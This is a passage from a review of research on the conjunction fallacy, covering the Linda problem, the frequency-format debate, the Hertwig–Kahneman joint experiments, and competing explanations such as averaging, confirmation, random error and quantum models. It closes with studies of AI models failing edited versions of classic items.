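Small changes to the question greatly reduced the error rate. It fell to 31% when students also estimated the percentage of men over 55 before they came to the combined group, to 25% when they instead gave counts out of 100 men, and to 11% with both changes. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that thinking of individual men helps people see that one group lies inside the other. Nothing they tried with untrained students in the Linda problem worked nearly as well.

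### Do frequencies remove the error?

The improvement with counts became the center of a long dispute. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer argued that errors such as the conjunction fallacy disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, and that probability theory need not apply to a single event, such as Linda being a bank teller. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky replied that people do make meaningful comparisons between single events. For example, a particular person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, even if nobody can put a number on either probability.

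They also pointed out that they had themselves discovered the effect of asking for counts, and they predicted that it would depend on seeing both categories together. They asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women like Linda. Of the 36 students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. When different students estimated each number, the median answer was 13–20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for bank tellers who were active feminists. Asking for a frequency therefore did not stop people from giving the narrower category a higher number.

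Hertwig and Gigerenzer had another explanation for why counts help. "How many" has only a mathematical meaning, so respondents don't have to guess what "probable" means. When asked how many of 200 women like Linda fit each description, none of 20 students broke the conjunction rule in one study and 3 of 23 did in another. The rate stayed low, at 4 of 25, when the question left out the size of the group. But 16 of 24 students broke the rule when the question kept the 200 women and asked for the probability that Linda, chosen from them at random, fit each description.

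They also tried to meet respondents' expectation that the sketch was relevant by first asking how typical Linda was of each group. Having already used the sketch, respondents should have been freer to interpret "probable" mathematically. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and among students who thought aloud it fell from 82% to 27%. But the preliminary question apparently led many students to the right ranking for a bad reason. Of the 16 who thought aloud after answering it and ranked the conjunction lowest, seven said that nobody could be both a bank teller and a feminist, and only five mentioned that one group included the other.

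*Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?* (Neace, Michaud and colleagues, 2008) attributes the difference in answers between the frequency and probability versions to the mention of a group of women rather than to the wording. Earlier comparisons had usually mentioned 100 or 200 women only in the frequency version, so the wording and the group changed together. Neace and colleagues varied them separately with 193 students.

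| | Rank probabilities | Estimate probabilities | Estimate frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "100 women who are like Linda" | 74% broke the rule | 33% | 31% |
| No stated group | 71% | 68% | 60% |

When the question stated a group, students who estimated probabilities did as well as those who estimated frequencies. When it didn't, using the word "many" helped little. This counts against the idea that the word "probable" is the main source of the errors. But the error rates varied widely. Across the five experiments, between 33% and 71% of students broke the rule when they estimated probabilities for a stated group. The rate in Hertwig and Gigerenzer's study, 16 of 24 (67%), falls within that range.

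The layout of the answer also mattered. When Neace and colleagues printed blanks in the form "__ out of __", only about a third of students made the error, fewer than with probabilities. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had used similar blanks, even in the version that did not give the size of the group, so their students had to supply a total. Doing so may have made the groups easy to compare, regardless of any effect of the word "frequency".

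### The joint experiments

Hertwig suspected that the 1996 result depended on the word "and". When he repeated the test in Munich with 1,000 women, the average estimates were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". About 30% of those who saw the version with "and" asked the experimenter whether it meant women who were both or women who were either.

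Kahneman accepted that "and" could be ambiguous but doubted that this explained the effect. He and Hertwig agreed to test this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They used the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which can hardly be read as meaning people in either group. Hertwig expected this wording to remove the effect and Kahneman expected it not to. Each participant was asked about only one of the groups being compared, along with zero, one or five unrelated filler groups, and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to each.

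| Average estimate out of 100 | One filler | No filler | Five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With fillers, the two wordings gave much the same results, and both conjunctions got higher estimates than bank tellers. Without fillers, the effect disappeared for "and are", as Hertwig had predicted, but remained for "and", though nobody had expected the overall pattern.

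Some participants may well have taken "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, but probably most did not. That combined group would include all the feminists, so it could not be smaller than the feminists alone, yet in all three experiments participants gave well lower estimates for "bank tellers and feminists" than for feminists. A second sketch, of a bohemian dropout called James, gave stronger support for Hertwig. Without fillers, participants estimated 19.8 Republicans, 45.1 artists and 42.7 "Republicans and artists", but only 20.0 who were "Republicans and are artists".

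Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that fillers make people compare groups and that comparing groups encourages the effect, but disagreed about why it does. Kahneman thought comparison leads people to judge by the typical member of a group, while a single question prompts them to analyze the wording. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers and barely changed the estimate for the conjunction. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override the representativeness heuristic.

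The replication with 1,032 participants mentioned earlier tested the version without fillers on a larger sample. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports average estimates for Linda of 9.9 bank tellers, 18.8 "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 "bank tellers and are feminists". The unambiguous wording made no difference this time. Its estimate was close to the 21.8 found in 2001, but the estimate for bank tellers was less than half as high as in 2001.

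The sketch of James produced no conjunction effect. Participants estimated 18.4 Republicans, against 15.2 and 15.5 for the two conjunctions. The sign that people had added Republicans and artists together also disappeared. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the sketch of James matched its stereotype less well, since participants expected only 36 of 100 people like James to be artists but 58 of 100 people like Linda to be feminists. These results greatly weaken the objection about "and", at least for Linda, but they also show that not every sketch produces the effect.

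### How many errors are misreadings?

The "not a feminist" reading has better support. Hertwig and Gigerenzer review several attempts to prevent it, whose results varied widely. Wording such as "may or may not be active in the feminist movement" cut the error rate from 75% to 21% in one study but did not have the predicted effect in another. They also describe an experiment in which Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people who had done the Linda problem what they had taken "bank teller" to mean. Thirty-two had broken the rule, but only 16 of them had read the statement as covering tellers whether or not they were feminists. On this count, the true error rate was 26%, half the apparent rate. That figure may be too low, because people who have just given an answer have some reason to choose the interpretation that justifies it.

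A more direct remedy is to list "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, so that people have no reason to read "bank teller" that way. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) used this method in *The conjunction fallacy*, and the error became less common but remained widespread. This reading also cannot explain the error when separate groups each see only one statement, as in the Poland forecasts.

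Other experiments ruled out more than one misreading at once. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) had people bet on statements that were unambiguously conjunctions, and found that betting did not reduce errors. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson used bets that discouraged people from misreading "and" or taking the single statement to exclude the other event, but errors were still frequent. Tentori and Crupi (2012) controlled for how participants interpreted "and", using a procedure that Hertwig and two colleagues had devised to support the objection, and their results contradicted those of Hertwig's team.

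Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026) tested for the fallacy without using stories in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*. They had 41 people watch a stream of abstract visual features and then judge how probable single and combined features were, and errors were rare. In a second experiment, 56 people judged combinations of color, shape and pattern. Error rates approached those of the classic problems only when participants had to rank many statements at once or remember earlier estimates. The rates dropped when participants judged only one conjunction and one of its parts. Misread stories cannot explain the errors that remained, but the low rates elsewhere suggest that stories contribute to errors in the classic problems. However, these participants had also seen how often the features occurred, while people given the Linda problem have not observed any such frequencies.

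Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain only part of the effect. Some of the 85% who chose "feminist bank teller" probably meant something defensible, and Dulany and Hilton's figures suggest that they could be as many as half. Misunderstanding is less likely to explain the rest, because people also break the rule when they give percentages, when they place bets and when the wording rules out the innocent readings. Many of them seem to understand the question but fail to notice what follows from it. One of Neace and colleagues' participants, asked to explain an answer, wrote that there cannot be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, and added, "I didn't think of that earlier".

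## Does resemblance cause the error?

Misunderstanding explains only some of the wrong answers, so something else must mislead the people who understand the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to resemblance, and two of their findings support this explanation. Rankings of probability nearly matched rankings of resemblance, and the error almost disappeared when they replaced Linda's description with "31-year-old woman".

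The second result matters more because it comes from an experimental change rather than a correlation. The statements about Linda were the same with and without the description, so their wording alone cannot produce the error. A belief that bank tellers tend to be feminists cannot produce it either, since people would hold that belief with or without the description. The error must depend on what the description suggests about Linda.

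### What else the description changes

The description makes Linda resemble a feminist, but it also raises the probability that she is one, provides evidence that she is, and makes it less surprising to learn that she is a feminist bank teller. Any of these could lead people to the wrong answer.

People could make the same error by judging how surprising an outcome is, rather than how well it resembles a description. Hearing that a tennis champion lost the first set is more surprising than hearing that she lost the first set but won the match, so anyone who treats "less surprising" as "more probable" will break the conjunction rule. Maguire, Moser and colleagues argue in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018) that people usually judge likelihood by how much an outcome would make them revise their beliefs. Four heads in a row may suggest a biased coin, while four heads followed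 by two tails looks more ordinary. The conjunction effect shrank when they reworded problems so that participants had nothing to learn from the outcome.

Tversky and Kahneman had considered surprise and rejected it as a full explanation. Respondents gave no sign of having understood the question that way, and it would be absurd to bet on the less surprising of two outcomes when the other includes it. Tversky and Kahneman took much the same view of informativeness. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is more useful than one of 3% to 12%, though less likely to be right, and "feminist bank teller" is a more informative guess about Linda than "bank teller". They allowed that surprise and informativeness might both make the error easier to produce.

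Critics also complain that representativeness is too vague to test. As Tentori explains in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, Gigerenzer and others objected that the theory does not specify what makes an outcome representative, or when and how often the error should occur. For example, a researcher could not have used it to predict that the sketch of James would fail to produce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman also counted an outcome as representative if the case tends to produce it, even if the two do not resemble each other, so the term covers a great deal.

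A narrower definition makes the theory testable, but some experiments count against it. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) apply the theory only to judgments about whether someone belongs to a group whose typical members people can picture. They cite experiments from 1991 in which Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen found frequent errors in questions about imaginary aliens, for whom people have no stereotypes. Errors were also frequent when the two parts concerned different people, as in "Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist", where the fact about Linda cannot make Bob a better match for any group.

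Tenenbaum and Griffiths offered a more exact definition in 2001. They measured how representative evidence is of a hypothesis by

log [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)].

In the earlier example, Linda's description fitted 30% of feminist tellers and 4.8% of all tellers. If it fits about 1% of all women, the ratio inside the brackets is roughly 30 for "feminist teller" and 5 for "teller". The narrower group is the better match, as the theory requires. But the formula measures how strongly the description supports each hypothesis, so this version of representativeness is hard to tell apart from a rival, the confirmation account.

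### Averaging the two probabilities

A simpler possibility is that people judge each part separately and then average the results when they should multiply:

estimate for "A and B" = w × P(A) + (1 − w) × P(B),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that Linda is a feminist and a 10% chance that she is a bank teller. With equal weights, the estimate for both is 45%. In the version that Nilsson and colleagues proposed in 2009, the lower probability counts for more. If it gets 80% of the weight, the estimate falls to 24%, still well above the 10% for "bank teller".

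Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, think people average like this by default, especially if they are weak with numbers. Among 213 people from the Swedish population, those with better numerical skills committed the fallacy slightly less often, but the rate was high at every level of skill.

Better evidence for averaging comes from a game with no personalities to picture. Marshall and Meins told 82 psychology undergraduates about a single player competing against a team of two. Each of the three people had a bag of colored poker chips. The single player had to draw a stated color to win, while both members of the team had to draw it. If both sides or neither succeeded, they replaced the chips and played again. One team member had the same mix of chips as the single player, so the team could never be more likely to win. The students rated each side's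 chances from 0 to 100 and made an error if they rated the team higher.

| Single player's chance per draw | Team members' chances | Chance that both succeed | Average of the members' chances | Students who made the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% and 75% | 19% | 50% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 25% and 25% | 6% | 25% | 30.5% |
| 75% | 75% and 75% | 56% | 75% | 26.8% |
| 75% | 75% and 25% | 19% | 50% | 19.5% |

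The average of the team's chances is higher than the single player's chance only in the first row, which is also the only row where most students made the error. Averaging predicts this pattern, but it does not explain the errors in the other rows. Marshall and Meins discuss the results in terms of representativeness, on the view that people see a likely draw as representative, which is a very broad use of the term.

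The runner problem is much harder to explain by averaging, because 48% of students ranked the conjunction above both of its parts, and an average can't be higher than both of the numbers averaged. Averaging should also have produced errors about the "31-year-old woman", unless people thought she was no more likely to be a feminist than a bank teller.

The averaging rule also ignores how the two parts are related. Tversky and Kahneman found that people think a student is more likely to be in the top half of the class in both mathematics and physics than in the top half in one and the bottom half in the other. Each part has a probability of about 50%, so any rule that uses only those two numbers gives both combinations the same estimate. For the same reason, averaging cannot explain why people correctly gave a low rank to Bill being bored by music and playing jazz for a hobby.

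Tversky and Kahneman concluded that averaging could not be the general explanation, but might cause some errors when people receive the probabilities as numbers, much as they do with the chips.

### How much the evidence supports the detail

Averaging makes the probability of the added event the important thing. Tentori, Crupi and Russo propose in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (2013) that what matters is how strongly the evidence supports the added event. Philosophers call this support confirmation. A description confirms A when

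P(A given the description) > P(A),

and it disconfirms A when the inequality goes the other way. The difference between the two probabilities is a simple measure of how much.

High probability and strong support usually go together, as they do for Linda's feminism, but it is possible to separate them. In one of the team's problems, O. has a degree in violin performance, and participants choose the most probable of three statements:

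- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Suppose a participant thinks that 2% of people give music lessons and 90% own an umbrella. Learning about O.'s degree might raise the estimate for music lessons to 50% and leave the one for the umbrella at 90%. The umbrella is still more probable, but the degree supports only the music lessons. If the chance that O. is a mountaineer is 2%, equal-weight averaging gives 46% for the statement with the umbrella and 26% for the one with the lessons, so participants who average should make more errors with the umbrella.

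Instead, 83% of the wrong answers were for the music lessons and 17% for the umbrella. In a second problem, which had no description, the choices were that someone was Swiss, Swiss and able to ski, or Swiss with a driving license. Participants thought the license was more probable than skiing but that being Swiss gave more support to skiing, and 79% of the wrong answers were for skiing. These results are strong evidence that probability alone does not make a detail attractive. But each participant could choose only one statement, so we can't tell from the 17% how many people would have chosen the umbrella if the music lessons had not been an option.

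The full account also includes the support that B gives to A, which helps explain the runner example. A fast second half-mile and a fast mile are each good evidence for the other, so either can serve as the well-supported detail that makes the other more attractive. *Coherence and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2025) considers a related proposal, that the fallacy depends on coherence, or how well the events fit together.

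In 2025, Chung, Dorst, Mandelkern and Mascarenhas replied that the 2013 experiments had not controlled for conversational relevance. Someone who hears about a violin degree has a reason to wonder about music lessons, but not about umbrellas. People may ignore the umbrella because it seems irrelevant, not because the degree doesn't support it. If so, a detail's high probability could still cause the error, as long as the detail is relevant to the conversation.

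Other experiments have not found the connection that the confirmation account predicts. Schupbach (2012) tested an earlier version of the account in *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?*, found cases that met all its conditions but did not tend to produce the fallacy, and concluded that confirmation was at best a weak cause. In *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) gave 80 students and staff five problems, including those about Linda, Bill and the violinist. Participants who saw more support for the added event also thought it more probable, but they were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy. The study used only added events that the evidence supported, so its result counts against the idea that more support means more errors, but less clearly against the idea that some support is necessary.

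### Correct reasoning with random errors

The explanations so far all assume that people use the wrong method. Costello and Watts argue that the method is right and only its execution is unreliable. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling past episodes and counting those in which the event happened. Each time they check an episode, there is a small chance d that they misread it, counting an event that did not happen or missing one that did. On average, this gives

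estimate = P + d − 2dP,

where P is the estimate they would give with perfect recall. The formula pulls estimates toward 50%, and individual estimates also vary at random around that average.

If d is 10% and the true probabilities are 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller", the average estimates are 14% and 13.2%. These are in the right order, but so close that chance will reverse them nearly four times in ten for someone who recalls 100 episodes. If the true probabilities were 50% and 20%, the averages would be 50% and 26%, and a reversal would be very rare. The model predicts that errors are most common when B is improbable and A is nearly certain given B, a pattern that earlier experiments had found.

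It also fits the order of the poker-chip results. The team's chance was 6 percentage points below the single player's in the first row of the table, 19 points below in the next two and 56 points below in the last. Errors became rarer as this gap grew.

The most striking evidence that Costello and Watts offer is a test in which the errors should cancel out. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

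Suppose the true values are 70% and 5% on the left and 4% and 71% on the right. With d at 10%, the average estimates are 66% and 14% on the left, and 13.2% and 66.8% on the right. All four are wrong, but each side adds up to 80%. In two experiments, the two sides of people's actual estimates were also very close to equal. Costello and Watts doubt that any rule of thumb could produce this match.

Weighted averaging, however, can produce this balance. In the version by Nilsson and colleagues, people give more weight to the lower probability when estimating "A and B" and to the higher one when estimating "A or B". If the larger weight is 80% in both cases, the estimates in this example are 18% and 57%, which add up to 75%, the same as 70% plus 5%. The balance is therefore good evidence that people's estimates are more orderly than they look, but it does not show that people are following probability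 theory.

Tversky and Kahneman had already rejected what they called a "truth plus error" model. They quoted the statistician Dennis Lindley's opinion that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", but suspected that the incoherence was more than superficial. Several results support them. Random error of this kind can produce the fallacy at most half the time, but 85% of participants chose "feminist bank teller". Costello and Watts answer that better-controlled studies generally find rates of about 50% or lower, and that the limit disappears if conjunctions are harder to recall accurately than single events. But Tentori's review of much the same literature concludes that a suitable problem can easily produce the error in more than half of judgments.

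A more serious problem is that random errors should cancel out when researchers average many people's answers, so under this model the average estimate for the conjunction can never be higher than the average for its part. Yet the conjunction had the higher average both in the rating version of the Linda problem and in the frequency estimates that Chandrashekar and colleagues collected. The model also doesn't easily explain why people stopped making the error when Linda was described only as a "31-year-old woman". If they thought few such women were bank tellers, both true probabilities must have been small and therefore close together, which is when random error should produce the fallacy most often.

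### Quantum models

Some researchers use the mathematics of quantum theory to model judgment, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. These models treat a person's state of mind like polarized light and each question like a filter that changes the light as it passes. A filter at right angles to the light's polarization blocks it completely, but if another filter at 45 degrees comes first, a quarter of the light gets through both. Similarly, people may find it easier to imagine Linda as a bank teller once they have thought of her as a feminist. The runner problem is again an obstacle, because the light that passes both filters can never exceed the light that passes the first, so a simple model of this kind cannot make a conjunction more probable than both its parts. Tentori and Crupi (2013), in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, argue that existing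 findings either contradict the approach or give it limited support. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, proved that classical models can also reproduce essentially any results from a sequence of questions if answering one question can change the state of mind, so the fallacy gives no special reason to prefer quantum theory.

### Evidence from children

If stereotypes cause the error, children who have not yet learned them should make it less often. Marshall and Meins review several studies that suggest this is so. In 1995 Davidson described an elderly person to children and found that conjunction fallacies became more common between ages 7 and 12. In their own earlier work from 2024, Marshall and Meins found that background information about a character increased errors among adults and children aged 10 and 11, but made no difference to younger children.

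Younger children's answers, though, were about what guessing would produce, so they did not reason better. In a version of the chip game with teddy bears and building bricks, 71 children aged 4 and 5 chose the wrong team 56% to 59% of the time, whatever the bears' chances. Sensitivity to the description therefore seems to develop with age. This does not single out resemblance as the cause of the error, because a child who has learned what old people are typically like will also find the matching detail more probable and better supported.

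Marshall and Meins also tested whether people who make errors about Linda and Bill make them about chips too, as they should if one habit of mind causes both. Among the 82 students the correlation was a weak .24, though a strong one was unlikely with only a few problems of each kind. There was no correlation among the youngest children, and in a second study with 148 children it appeared only at ages 10 and 11.

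In a third study, of 76 adults, thinking aloud reduced errors about people but not errors about chips. If both came from the same quick impression, slowing down should have helped with both. The conjunction fallacy plausibly has more than one cause: an impression of the person, which people can correct on reflection, and a faulty way of combining numbers, which reflection alone does not fix. Winman and colleagues also think two mechanisms are involved, averaging and confirmation.

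### Tests on language models

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave conjunction problems to Jev, an AI model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered the original Linda problem correctly in all 500 trials and an edited version wrongly in all 500. Across 30 further problems, it was wrong 54% of the time. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, saw a similar pattern when they made famous puzzles trivially easy with small edits, and they attributed the failures partly to memorization of the originals. Imperatrice and colleagues do not claim to have established that memorization caused Jev's errors, but their result shows that a right answer to a famous test item is poor evidence that a model can apply the conjunction rule elsewhere. The result does not help decide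 between explanations of the human error, because a model can reach the same wrong answer by a different route.
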